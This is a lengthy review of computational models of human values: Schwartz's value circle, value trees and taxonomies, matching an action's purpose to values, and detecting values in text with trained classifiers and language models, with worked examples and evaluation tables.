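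The job of captain appears under both power and universalism, which are opposites on the value circle, although Heidari and colleagues say that an action promoting one value can hardly attain its opposite. They avoid a contradiction by crediting the villager only with the value she was pursuing. If she becomes captain for the sake of universalism, the job satisfies her universalism but not her power. The trees therefore link actions to the values they are meant to serve and leave out side effects. For example, organising a free event costs money, but the event tree cannot count this against power. Attending a free event also serves exactly the same values in the tree as attending a commercial one, so the tree gives a villager no reason to prefer either.

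Heidari and colleagues suggest giving each agent only some of the tree's branches, to represent a personal outlook. Of the two environmentalists who disagree about car batteries, one would have "buy an electric car" under universalism and the other would have "take public transport". One person may play a sport for achievement, because she wants to win, and another for tradition, because he plays to be with his friends. This is a simple way to make agents differ, but the tree doesn't record the belief that explains why a branch is missing. If the man who distrusts batteries learned that they had become cleaner, the modeller would have to add the electric car to his tree by hand.

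The village trees also simplify by giving each concrete value the same importance as the basic value at the root, so a villager who cares a great deal about power must care just as much about wealth and authority. A real person may well want money without wanting to be mayor, and the 2012 split of power allows for this.

### Values that a program can check

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, give a general definition that allows different branches to have different importance. A value taxonomy, their version of a value tree, is a triple V = (N, E, I):

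- N is a set of nodes. Some are labels for abstract concepts, such as "fairness". Others are properties, which are statements that a computer can check against the state of the world.
- E is a set of links, each running from a more general node to a more specific one. A node may have several parents, as "equal treatment" does under both "social justice" and "equality", but the links may not form a loop. Mathematicians call such a structure a directed acyclic graph.
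- I is a function that gives each node an importance or leaves it undefined. Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1, for a value that somebody opposes, to 1.

Properties can appear only at the bottom of the tree. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) explain in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* that it would be odd for a property, which is a concrete test, to be the parent of an abstract idea. If properties could appear at any level, a designer would also have to decide whether the higher ones should count for more.

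Importance must be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno want the order of the children not to matter. If all the children have the same importance, the parent should share it, and making a child more important should never make the parent less so. These requirements lead them to an average, and they use the simple mean. Suppose a villager's tree has only authority and wealth under power. If power has an importance of 0.6 and authority 0.4, wealth must have 0.8. If power has 0.9 and authority 0.2, wealth would need 1.6, which is outside the scale, so the importance of either power or authority has to change.

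Their running example is fairness in uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for small favours, such as the loan of some chairs for a party. A community of single mothers first understood fairness as give and take, because they wanted to keep out people who ask for help and never offer any. That definition did not suit a second community, whose volunteers support older people, since the older people mostly ask. There, fairness came to mean that the volunteers share the work evenly. The taxonomy keeps both meanings under "fairness" and grounds them in three properties:

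- p1: a person's requests for help are in proportion to their offers.
- p2: a person's requests are in proportion to the number of times they were actually chosen to help.
- p3: the distribution of tasks among volunteers differs from a perfectly even one by less than a set threshold.

Each community then assigns its own importance to each property. The group supporting older people assigns 0 to p1 and p2, and 0.9 to p3. The single mothers, after seeing the new property, assign 0.8 to p1, 0 to p2 and 0.7 to p3.

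Osman and d'Inverno measure how well a community's behaviour fits its values by multiplying the importance of each relevant property by how far the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging the results. In their example, p1 has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and p3 has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9, so the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. Behaviour that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. This makes scores hard to compare between communities that assign different importance to the properties.

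A formula that a computer can check may not match what its designer intended. Osman and d'Inverno describe p1 as a way to stop people asking for more than they offer, but their formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1. Someone who asked for help ten times and offered it twice would score 5 and count as fair. Inverting the ratio fixes the example, but a designer who copied the original formula into a working system would build an app that rewards the greedy members whom the single mothers wanted to keep out.

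If a tree ends in properties, mapping actions to values could be partly automated. A program that can predict an action's effects could work out which properties the action helps satisfy, and so which values it promotes, even if nobody had listed the action in advance. However, most such properties would not capture an action's purpose. A volunteer who helps in order to look good has the same effect on p3 as one who helps out of concern. Osman and d'Inverno do allow properties about the action itself, such as a ban on lying, and they leave the choice of logical language to the designer.

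### Restoring the circle

A collection of trees doesn't show how the values at the roots relate to one another. A modeller could therefore build a villager who cares intensely about both universalism and power, which Schwartz's theory makes unlikely. Cranefield and colleagues rule this out by stating that two conflicting values cannot both be important to the agent, and that closely aligned values should have compatible importance. Heidari and colleagues express the same idea as two numerical conditions.

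The values are numbered from 1 to 10 around the circle: universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity and benevolence. Each value V has an importance τ(V) between 0 and 100, where 0 means the value plays no part. A constant c, between 1 and 100, controls how tightly the circle constrains these importances.

The compatibility condition limits how far the importance of two values may differ. If the shorter way round the circle from A to B takes d steps, then

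|τ(A) − τ(B)| ≤ d × c.

The conflict condition applies to opposite values, which are five steps apart. If both play a part, their importance must add up to roughly 100:

100 − c/2 ≤ τ(A) + τ(B) ≤ 100 + c/2.

If B is not involved, τ(A) must be at least 50. Heidari and colleagues add this rule because a value of low importance would hardly affect behaviour in a model where decisions also depend on norms and goals. They drop the rule when decisions depend only on values.

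Heidari and colleagues prefer c = 20. Suppose universalism has an importance of 70. Its opposite is power, and their importances must add up to between 90 and 110, so power must lie between 20 and 40. Self-direction and benevolence are universalism's neighbours, so they may differ from it by at most 20 and must lie between 50 and 90. Stimulation and conformity are two steps away and may be anywhere from 30 to 100. Tradition, three steps away, may be anywhere from 10 to 100. The compatibility condition puts no limit on power, because five steps allow a difference of 100.

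A larger c loosens both conditions, while a very small c makes everybody nearly the same. With c = 1, opposite values must add up to between 99.5 and 100.5 and may differ by at most 5, so no value that has an active opposite can exceed 52.75.

The compatibility condition can't apply to values with an importance of 0, although the formula as written covers all ten values. For example, the village model leaves out benevolence, so universalism, at 70, would differ from its neighbour benevolence by 70 points, when the maximum allowed is 20. The obvious fix is to apply the condition only to values with an importance above 0.

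But leaving values out also weakens the circle's constraints. A villager with universalism at 70, power at 40, self-direction at 90 and tradition at 80 satisfies both conditions in the four-value model, even though self-direction and tradition belong to opposed groups. The conflict condition doesn't rule this out because self-direction's exact opposite in the numbering is security, which the model omits. If the model included all ten values, self-direction at 90 would limit security to at most 20, and tradition, as security's neighbour, to at most 40. A modeller who uses only a few values should therefore check the broad oppositions separately.

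The conditions are also stricter than the theory. Schwartz's oppositions are tendencies across many people and allow exceptions, but the conflict condition allows none beyond the margin set by c. The equal steps are a convenience, and Heidari and colleagues let modellers set their own distances, for example 15 between universalism and self-direction but 5 between power and achievement.

### General values or values for one setting

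None of these formal devices identifies the concrete values that belong in the middle of a tree. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues offer a method for finding them, called Axies, and question whether designers should start from general values. They point out that someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. They also suspect that residents asked about energy policy would find it easier to choose between "landscape preservation" and "energy independence" than between security and self-direction.

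Axies starts from a collection of written opinions about one subject. Three people each read some of them and write down the values they find. A language model represents the opinions as vectors. To show readers a wider range of opinions, the program always picks the one that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values the reader has already listed. The three readers then merge their lists, discussing the most similar pairs of values first.

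Liscio and colleagues had two groups of three do this for two sets of Dutch opinions, 59,461 about relaxing COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 about a municipality's energy policy. Reading took each person a little over an hour and merging took each group about two hours, so each list took roughly nine person-hours. The lists had 9 to 14 values, such as "mental health" and "economic security" for COVID-19.

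The team compared these lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with training in policy rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker, without knowing which list it came from. Seventy-two online workers judged how clear and how easy to tell apart the values were, and used them to label 100 opinions on each subject. The table shows Cliff's delta, the chance that a score from the Axies lists beats one from Schwartz's list, minus the chance of the reverse. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means the Axies lists tended to score higher.

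| Measure | COVID-19 | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to policymakers | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Clarity | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.74 |
| Ease of telling values apart | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Number of labels per opinion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between people labelling | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The agreement result matters most for mapping actions. Workers agreed more when they labelled opinions with specific values than with Schwartz's, even though they found Schwartz's values at least as clear. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of them reached what the team calls fair agreement. However, agreement was low for every list, and the workers had no training. Workers also applied more labels when using the specific values, but this is weaker evidence for energy, where they had 13 or 14 specific values to choose from and only ten of Schwartz's.

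There is weaker evidence that Axies gives the same result whoever uses it. Each value on one group's list shared at least some opinions with a value on the other group's list for the same subject, but that is an easy test to pass. The six people who made the lists were also all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands.

General values have advantages that this comparison doesn't measure. Cranefield and colleagues argue that people share them and keep them for much of their lives, so an agent can use the same values across unrelated tasks and explain its choices in the same terms. For example, someone who cares about health may eat cake on his birthday but walk to the shop to buy it, and a separate list of values for transport might miss the connection between the two choices. Specific lists also transfer badly. The policy raters found the COVID-19 list no more useful for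 energy policy than Schwartz's values (a delta of 0.07). For COVID-19, they tended to rate Schwartz's values above the energy list, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The value circle is another reason to keep general values, because it shows which values conflict, and the conditions that Heidari and colleagues wrote depend on knowing this. Nobody has a comparable map for values like "landscape preservation" and "energy independence", and Liscio and colleagues leave finding one to future research. Axies also needs a large body of opinions, which an invented fishing village doesn't have, although a modeller could collect opinions from people in a real one.

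Osman and d'Inverno prefer to take values from the people concerned, or from an institution that already has its own, rather than treat Schwartz's ten values as the definitive set. The firefighters they work with in Costa Rica hold very different values from those in Catalonia, and doctors at a Barcelona hospital use four principles of medical ethics. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can have any values as its roots, including Schwartz's.

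A designer can also combine the two approaches, with Schwartz's values at the top of the tree and values found through Axies in the middle. The labelled opinions give this some support. In the energy case, workers often used several specific values for opinions that others had labelled with universalism or self-direction, which we would expect if the specific values were branches of the general ones. But most of the overlaps were small. Stimulation and tradition had almost no overlap with either energy list, and achievement and conformity had almost no overlap with either COVID-19 list. A designer could leave such values out of the tree. A value like "energy independence" is harder to place because it might belong under security or self-direction, and people apply Schwartz's values too inconsistently for their labels to show which.

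## Matching the purpose of an action to a value in the tree

A value tree shows which values an action could serve. To tell which one it serves on a given occasion, a designer or program also needs the person's purpose. For example, if a villager organises a free event so that her poorer neighbours can come, her purpose falls under "equality", which belongs to universalism in the tree.

The purpose is easily confused with a foreseen side effect, a result that the person expects but does not act for. The organiser knows that the event will cost her money, but she isn't holding it to become poorer. The purpose is also easily confused with the action's usual function, which is what people normally do it for. Most donors to the village council may want to keep the school open, but a villager who hopes to be mayor may donate to win the council's goodwill. A program that inferred purpose from usual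 function would misidentify his.

### One act, several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), looked for the purpose of an action by asking "Why?" repeatedly. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill the water supply of a house. He is filling it because someone has poisoned the water and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" describes the same movement in wider terms. The pump also clicks as he works, but the clicking isn't part of his purpose because none of the answers include it.

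Anscombe also considered a man who knows the water is poisoned but pumps it only because that is his usual job and he wants his pay. On her account, he intentionally fills the water supply but does not intentionally poison anyone, because the poisoning, however terrible, is a side effect he foresees.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson describes someone who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. The person's reason, wanting light, explains why he turned on the light but not why he alerted the prowler.

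This is why one movement can belong at several places in a value tree. In the donation trees, the same gift is described both as keeping the village going and as making people more equal.

### Following the links upward

Heidari and colleagues already read their trees from the bottom up. The nodes above an action show which values it can satisfy, and each path from the action to the root is a line of reasoning with which the agent can justify it. With a stated purpose, a modeller can choose among the paths as follows:

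1. State the purpose in the form "in order to ...". If the answer names only a means, such as "to get some exercise", ask why again.
2. Find the concrete value that the purpose serves. If it serves more than one, take them all. If it serves none in the tree, record that there is no match.
3. Follow the links upward from each concrete value.
4. Stop at a basic value.
5. Keep every path found, together with the purpose that led to it.

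For the woman who plays a sport to win, the path runs from playing, through success, to achievement, because "successful" is one of the specific values that Schwartz groups under achievement. For the man who plays to be with his friends, Heidari and colleagues assign playing to tradition.

The second match is less obvious than the first. On Schwartz's list, "true friendship" belongs to benevolence and "sense of belonging" to security, and either fits "to be with my friends" at least as well as "respect for tradition" does. Asking "Why?" again may settle which value fits. The path leads to tradition if he answers that the group has met every Sunday since school and he would hate to see the custom die, and to benevolence if he answers that one of his friends is lonely. If he gives both answers, both paths stay, and a later step can weight them.

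The modeller also has to know when to stop asking. Anscombe thought the questions end when the person says what is desirable about what he wants, for instance that it is pleasant. With a tree, the modeller can stop as soon as an answer matches a concrete value. Going further would lose information, because nearly everybody would eventually give an answer like "to have a good life".

Matching the purpose to a concrete value first, rather than directly to one of Schwartz's ten basic values, also fits Liscio and colleagues' finding that people agree more often on specific values.

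### Who supplies the match

Some agents don't need this procedure because they start from a value. A villager in the fishing model first works out which of her values most needs attention and then looks for actions that serve it, so her purpose is set before she acts. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that also works from values to actions. A language model proposes sub-goals, such as a filled cup, based on how much the agent cares about each of seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten. A conventional planning program then finds the actions that reach each sub-goal. The plan also gives the purpose of preparatory acts. For example, reading a book in a dark room serves the agent's value of enrichment only if the agent has turned on the light, so it turns on the light in order to read.

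Even these agents need someone or something to supply the links. In the fishing village, the modellers drew them all by hand before the simulation began. Hand annotation is quick for fifteen actions and easy to inspect, but it limits the villagers to the purposes their modellers thought of. No villager can donate to win the council's goodwill, because neither donation tree that favours giving includes that purpose.

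#### "Counts as" links

Cranefield and colleagues use "counts as" links to attach values to their meal robot's plans. The idea comes from work on norms and institutions, where a rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, raising a hand counts as bidding in an auction. These links let a program reason about the motives for choosing a plan.

In the example, the links are numbers attached to plans in a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's goals and the plans that can achieve each one. Walking to the local pizzeria subtracts 20 from wealth and adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability. The robot would presumably walk there to get pizza, so the health benefit is a side effect, but these links don't distinguish side effects from purposes. Cranefield and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of link. Links between goals and values in the value tree show what something is for,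 while links between plans and values include any effect of the plan.

#### Deriving values from goal models

Software designers often write down a system's purposes before they write code. In *Identifying human values from goal models*, Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) tried to derive Schwartz's values from such records in Pharaon, a European project that develops technology to help older people stay independent and healthy. The project describes its requirements in motivational goal models, which contain functional goals (what the system should do), quality goals (how it should be) and emotional goals (how a person in a given role should feel when using it). Iqbal and colleagues looked for values in the emotional goals.

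The team randomly chose three of the project's six trial sites, in Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands, and analysed six goal models from them. Two analysts first tried the method on a model from a Spanish site, and the team left that model out of the results. Five analysts, all co-authors, then trained together and practised on one model. Afterwards, each analyst worked alone to assign values to all the emotional goals, and the group met once for each site to settle disagreements. A social scientist who knew Schwartz's theory well led these meetings.

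The six models contained 46 emotional goals, 23 of them distinct. The analysts found 79 occurrences of values, of which 20 were security and 15 self-direction. Universalism occurred only twice, conformity four times, and tradition never, though one sentence in the paper's discussion names universalism as the missing value. The analysts also found 28 of Schwartz's specific values, most often "sense of belonging" and "healthy", which suits a project about the health and social life of older people.

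The most useful result for matching is that the same feeling led to different values in different settings:

| What the system helps with | Role | Intended feeling | Basic values assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing health | Older adult | Informed | Self-direction, security |
| Managing health | Informal caregiver | Informed | Power, benevolence |
| Managing health | Older adult | Empowered | Self-direction, achievement |
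| Socialising | Older adult | Empowered | Self-direction, power |

A short statement of purpose such as "to be informed" is not enough for step 2 of the procedure. The matcher also needs information about who is acting and what the action is part of. For example, an older adult who knows about her own health can make her own decisions, while a relative who knows about it can be more helpful. In the analysts' view, the relative also needs some authority over people and resources to give good care.

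Iqbal and colleagues plan to compile a dictionary that maps emotional goals to basic values. Their table suggests that the dictionary would need separate entries for each role and activity. Otherwise, it would map a caregiver's goal of feeling "informed" to an older adult's values.

The study shows that trained people can agree on a mapping after discussing it. The team negotiated instead of measuring agreement statistically, so it is unclear how often they would have agreed without discussion. The team also had not asked the older adults or caregivers whether these were their values. The claim that any requirements engineer who has studied Schwartz's theory could do the same work is optimistic, given how much this team relied on its specialist.

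#### Naming values freely, then sorting them

A language model can do both parts of the match. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) presents SOLAR, a system that predicts how particular people will judge a quarrel. The data contain 18,669 judgments by the eight most active commenters on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

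Lee and Goldwasser assigned Schwartz's values by prompting the language model GPT-4o twice. They first asked it to name the values in a comment in free-form text, then to map those values to the most relevant of Schwartz's categories. The first step roughly corresponds to finding a concrete value, and the second to following the tree's upward links. But no fixed tree connects the two steps. GPT-4o may give similar comments different concrete values, and it maps those values to categories anew each time.

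Lee and Goldwasser also tried a version without Schwartz's categories. GPT-4o identified the conflicting values in each situation and which of them the commenter had favoured. Many of its descriptions were too specific to reuse, such as prioritising a girlfriend's plan to cook together, so the program grouped similar ones under 111 broader headings.

To test the versions, Lee and Goldwasser gave GPT-4o five examples from a commenter's past and asked whether the same person would find the behaviour in a new situation acceptable. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of predictions of each judgment that were right with the share of true cases the model found. A situation counted as controversial if fewer than 70 per cent of commenters agreed on it.

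| How the system chose the five examples | All situations | Controversial situations |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the person's comments | 74.99 | 55.40 |
| By similarity of the situations | 76.78 | 55.66 |
| By Schwartz's ten values | 75.81 | 55.00 |
| By freely named values and trade-offs | 78.06 | 60.63 |

Schwartz's values helped very little. They did slightly better than choosing comments at random on all situations, and slightly worse than random on controversial ones. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that ten fixed values are too abstract for such varied opinions. That may be right, but the freely named values also had the advantage of showing which value the person had put first. A fairer comparison would have recorded trade-offs between Schwartz's values too.

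These scores measure how useful the labels were for prediction, and accurate labels may not be useful for that. Nobody checked whether people would have assigned the same values, which Lee and Goldwasser list as a limitation. They also labelled comments about other people's behaviour, so the values are those of the commenter, who may know little about why anybody in the story acted.

#### An automatic match to a tree

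No published program seems to take a stated purpose, find its place in a tree with Schwartz's values at the root, and follow the links upward. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025) propose the closest design in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*. They point out that an earlier agent of the same type needed somebody to list in advance which values each action promotes. They propose instead to describe each action in a text that reflects the motivations and objectives behind it. A trained language model would then estimate from the text how far the action promotes or demotes each of Schwartz's nineteen values.

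Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez implemented the design and tried it in a simulated British election in which agents with different values choose between Labour and the Conservatives. But the nineteen values form a flat list with no concrete values beneath them, so the program cannot report the path from an action to a value. The texts also summarise each party's ideology, which is the party's motivation and may differ from the voter's. For example, someone might vote Labour to please her father.

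Value Lens (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) uses language models to identify whether an available action promotes or undermines values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) extracts value profiles with a model that represents values in a hierarchy. Neither aims to match an agent's stated purpose to a concrete value in a designer's tree.

The missing program would need few new techniques. Once it has found the right concrete value, following links to the root is a routine search, even when a node has several parents. The difficult part is step 2, deciding that "so the Sunday game doesn't die out" belongs under respect for tradition. For that step, the program would need the person's role and situation as input, as well as the sentence.

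### Mixed purposes

People often act for several reasons at once. One way to decide which reasons matter is to ask, for each one, whether the person would still have acted without it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to texts that give advice. It prompts a language model to count a value as present only if removing it would change the final recommendation, not merely because it is relevant to the situation, and to leave it out when in doubt.

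For the sport, the test is whether a woman would still play if nobody kept score, and whether she would still play with strangers. If she would quit in both cases, achievement and the value behind her wish to be with friends both stay on the list.

But the test fails when either reason would have been enough. Suppose a villager would donate for equality alone and would also donate just to keep the village going. The villager would still donate if either reason were removed, so by this test neither value mattered. A matcher should also check whether each reason would have been enough by itself, and keep those that would.

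### Hidden purposes and outside observers

A man who donates to a village to win goodwill will probably say that he did it for the village, and he may even care about the village. Davidson noted that someone can have a reason for an act and do it, but not for that reason. Checking that the stated purpose fits the act and that the person sincerely holds the value therefore does not show that the value motivated the act.

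People may also be mistaken about why they acted. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts choices that come from automatic intuitions and feelings with choices made by deliberately comparing the options with one's values. Somebody who chose by intuition may have to make up a purpose when asked for one, and even a matcher that works correctly will then follow the wrong path through the tree.

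A person's next action can reveal the purpose of the first. A donor who wants equality should be content to give anonymously, but one who wants goodwill has good reason not to. Suppose an observer thinks the two purposes equally likely at first, and expects 80 per cent of donors who want equality to accept an offer of anonymity, compared with 10 per cent of those who want goodwill. If the donor accepts, the probability that he wants equality rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. The donation itself doesn't help the observer distinguish the two purposes, because both kinds of donor give. These numbers are invented, and a real observer would have to estimate them from how people with known purposes behave.

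Programs that infer values from behaviour often ignore the purpose of an action. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) represents an agent's values as ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's basic values, and estimates them from observed sequences of actions by Bayesian updating. It also scores each action from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfies each value. If these scores depend only on the outward act, two people who donate for different purposes will look the same until their actions differ. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, has the same difficulty when two sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour.

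### Crediting the purpose or all the effects

After an agent acts, the program has to determine which values the action satisfied. Heidari and colleagues credit only the value that prompted the action, so the captain who took the job for universalism gets no credit toward power.

This rule stops one popular job from satisfying almost every value. If being mayor satisfied all three values it appears under, regardless of the mayor's purpose, it would be the best choice for nearly any villager. The rule also gives each action a single clear explanation.

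However, the captain does have authority over a crew. Under the rule, her satisfaction of power keeps falling as if she had no authority, so she will soon look for another way to satisfy it, perhaps by organising a commercial event. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Heidari and colleagues' remark that an action which satisfies benevolence may have a positive effect on universalism too.

Crediting only an action's purpose can leave out harm as well. Badea (2021), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, uses a standard example in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, can survive only by taking some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Badea scores every action +1, 0 or −1 on each value at stake. Taking the insulin scores +1 on Hal's life, −1 on Carla's life and −1 on property. Hal's purpose is only to save his own life, so a program that credited only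 purposes would record the +1 and miss the danger to Carla. These are not Schwartz's values, but such a program would also miss the harm when a villager's free event uses up money she needs.

*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* also scores all of an action's effects, which depend on the circumstances. Buying a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200 raises frugality and lowers quality. If the wooden table is half price, buying it raises both. The definition does not include the buyer's purpose.

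| Action and purpose | Credit for the purpose alone | Credit for all effects |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming captain, for universalism | Universalism rises | Universalism and power rise |
| Organising a free event, for equality | Universalism rises | Universalism rises, power falls with the money spent |
| Taking the insulin, to save Hal's life | Hal's life rises | Hal's life rises, Carla's life and property fall |
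| Buying an electric car to cut pollution, if the battery does more harm than a petrol engine | Universalism rises | Universalism falls |

The electric car differs from the other cases because the effects of buying it defeat the purpose of the purchase. A program should still explain the purchase by universalism, because that is the value the buyer acted for, but it should not count the purchase as good for the environment.

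Scoring all of an action's effects is difficult too, because there are endlessly many and a modeller must decide which to include. Some values also seem to depend on motive more than others do. Earning money makes a villager richer whatever her motive, so it is reasonable to raise her satisfaction of power. But if a man eats nothing on a fast day because he forgot to go shopping, it is much less clear that he has satisfied tradition.

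The choice between the two rules depends on how the number will be used. Heidari and colleagues cite a classification by Mercuur in which values can be used to motivate an action beforehand, evaluate it afterwards or justify the decision. A program needs the action's purpose for motivation and justification, and its effects for evaluation. For each action, a designer can record both the path that led to it and its effect on every value in the model.

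Zhang and colleagues' household agent comes close to this arrangement. It picks its sub-goals to serve particular values, but the evaluation scores each action on all seven values and must always give the same sequence of actions the same scores. An agent that tidies a room to make it safe can therefore also raise its score on stewardship (looking after the home), even if stewardship played no part in the decision.

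## Detecting values in written descriptions of actions

If a designer writes down an action and its purpose, deciding which values it serves becomes a text classification problem, in which a detector reads the description and gives each value a score. "A villager gives money to the council so that poorer children can go to school" might score 0.8 for universalism–concern, 0.6 for benevolence–caring and almost nothing for hedonism. Some detectors also give negative scores to values that an action demotes, such as power–resources here.

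A text can express several values or none, so a detector classifies the text separately for each value. Researchers build detectors mainly by training a classifier on texts that people have labelled, or by giving a large language model the definitions of the values and asking it which values a text expresses.

### Training a classifier

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez use a trained classifier to score their voting agent's options. In this classifier, the language model BERT turns an option's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network called the classification layer then turns those numbers into a promotion or demotion score for each of the nineteen values.

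BERT has learned a lot about language from large amounts of ordinary text, but it has not learned to sort texts by Schwartz's values. Researchers teach it to do so by fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples. For a classifier that only decides whether each value is present, fine-tuning usually goes like this:

1. The classifier processes a labelled text and produces a raw score z for each value, which can be any number.
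2. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts each raw score into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88.
3. The training program compares each p with the human label. If the labellers found the value in the text, the penalty is −ln(p), and if they did not, it is −ln(1 − p). When a value is present, a p of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a p of 0.1 costs 2.30.
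4. The program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to reduce the total penalty, then moves on to more texts.
5. After training, the researchers choose a threshold. If the threshold for humility is 0.3, the classifier reports humility whenever p is at least 0.3.

A low threshold for detecting a value finds more of the true cases but produces more false alarms. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.95 and got the best results by choosing a separate threshold for each value.

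### Prompting a language model

Value Lens, the system by de la Cruz Fernández and colleagues, needs no labelled examples for training. It works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model processes articles about a theory of values and writes a specification of each value, with a name, a description, the group it belongs to, tags and examples. Human experts then correct the specifications and add better tags and examples. For Schwartz's theory, the team used one article on the ten-value version and one on the nineteen-value version.

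In the second stage, a language model receives a text and the specifications, and lists the values the text refers to, explicitly or implicitly. Another model receives the text, the list and an intensity scale. It rates how strongly the text promotes or demotes each value and justifies the rating with evidence from the text.

| Intensity | What the text does |
|---|---|
| Strong support | Defends the value passionately and makes it central |
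| Mild support | Mentions the value favourably without dwelling on it |
| Neutral | Mentions the value without taking a side |
| Mild resistance | Questions or plays down the value indirectly |
| Strong resistance | Criticises or undermines the value directly and forcefully |
| Reframing | Accepts the value but changes its meaning or context |
| No values | Describes something without evaluating it |

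The first five levels form an ordered scale that a designer could convert into numbers from 2 to −2. Reframing has no obvious place on this scale, so an agent that needs a number for every value would need a separate rule for reframed values.

The main advantage of this design is that a designer can change the values without collecting thousands of new examples, whereas a trained classifier can detect only the values in its training data. In principle, someone could write a specification for "sustain village" and the other concrete values in the fishing village's trees, and have the model check for those.

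### How to score a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare values. In the largest of the collections described below, only 0.2 per cent of sentences express humility, so a detector that never reported humility would be right about it 99.8 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reports that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the detector finds):

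F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

There are two common ways to average F1 over several values. Suppose 100 texts express security–societal and 10 express humility, and a detector happens to report each value as often as it occurs.

| Value | True cases | Reports | Correct reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security–societal | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Humility | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
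| Both pooled | 110 | 110 | 82 | 0.75 |

Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the separate values, so it counts every value equally. It is 0.50 here. Micro F1 is 0.75, but it pools all the reports first and so mostly reflects the common values. For a designer whose villagers care about rare values, macro F1 or the scores for those values are therefore more useful.

### Everyday situations

Both designs need labelled texts for testing, and a trained classifier also needs them for learning. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built *ValueNet*, the collection closest to descriptions of actions, from short accounts of everyday situations. They found these accounts by searching an existing collection for keywords related to each of Schwartz's ten values. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then read the definition of one value and gave their attitude to the situation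 in light of it, answering "yes" (positive), "no" (negative) or "unrelated". The team converted these answers to 1, −1 and 0.

Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed a qualification test. Four workers judged each situation and agreed 64.9 per cent of the time. People choosing among three answers at random would agree about a third of the time, so researchers correct for chance with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa here is roughly (0.65 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.48, which is moderate. The team kept only situations on which at least three of the four workers agreed, leaving 21,374. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous situations, which a detector will still have to classify in use.

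A fine-tuned BERT model gave the right answer for 61 per cent of the test situations. Judging by the published scores, about half of those situations were labelled "no", so always answering "no" would have been right about half the time. For the value of power, BERT's accuracy was at most 41 per cent on any of the three versions of the data that the team tried. Another model, BART, reached 67 per cent overall, but according to the breakdown of its results, it identified none of the "no" cases. These two results cannot both be correct if half the cases were "no".

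Each label also concerns only one value. If the keyword search for words about equality found a donation, the workers judged it for universalism, and the data may contain no label showing that the donation went against power.

### Arguments

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) labelled arguments instead of situations. Its first classifiers had an average F1 of 0.25 across values, and the best score for a single value was 0.81. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection from 5,270 to 9,324 arguments. Most were short arguments that crowdworkers had written about controversial topics. The rest included comments on the future of Europe, newspaper editorials and sayings from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic religious texts.

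Every argument has a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise that gives the reason. For example, one argument opposes the conclusion that we should help the poor in secret. Its premise is that showing others how to help spreads the practice, and its labels are benevolence–caring and universalism–concern.

This collection is the most like a value tree because its labels have two levels. The lower level has 54 specific values, such as "be just" and "have a safe country". The upper level has 20 categories, including universalism–objectivity, which is not one of Schwartz's nineteen values. A detector that found "be just" in a text could use a fixed link to map it to universalism–concern.

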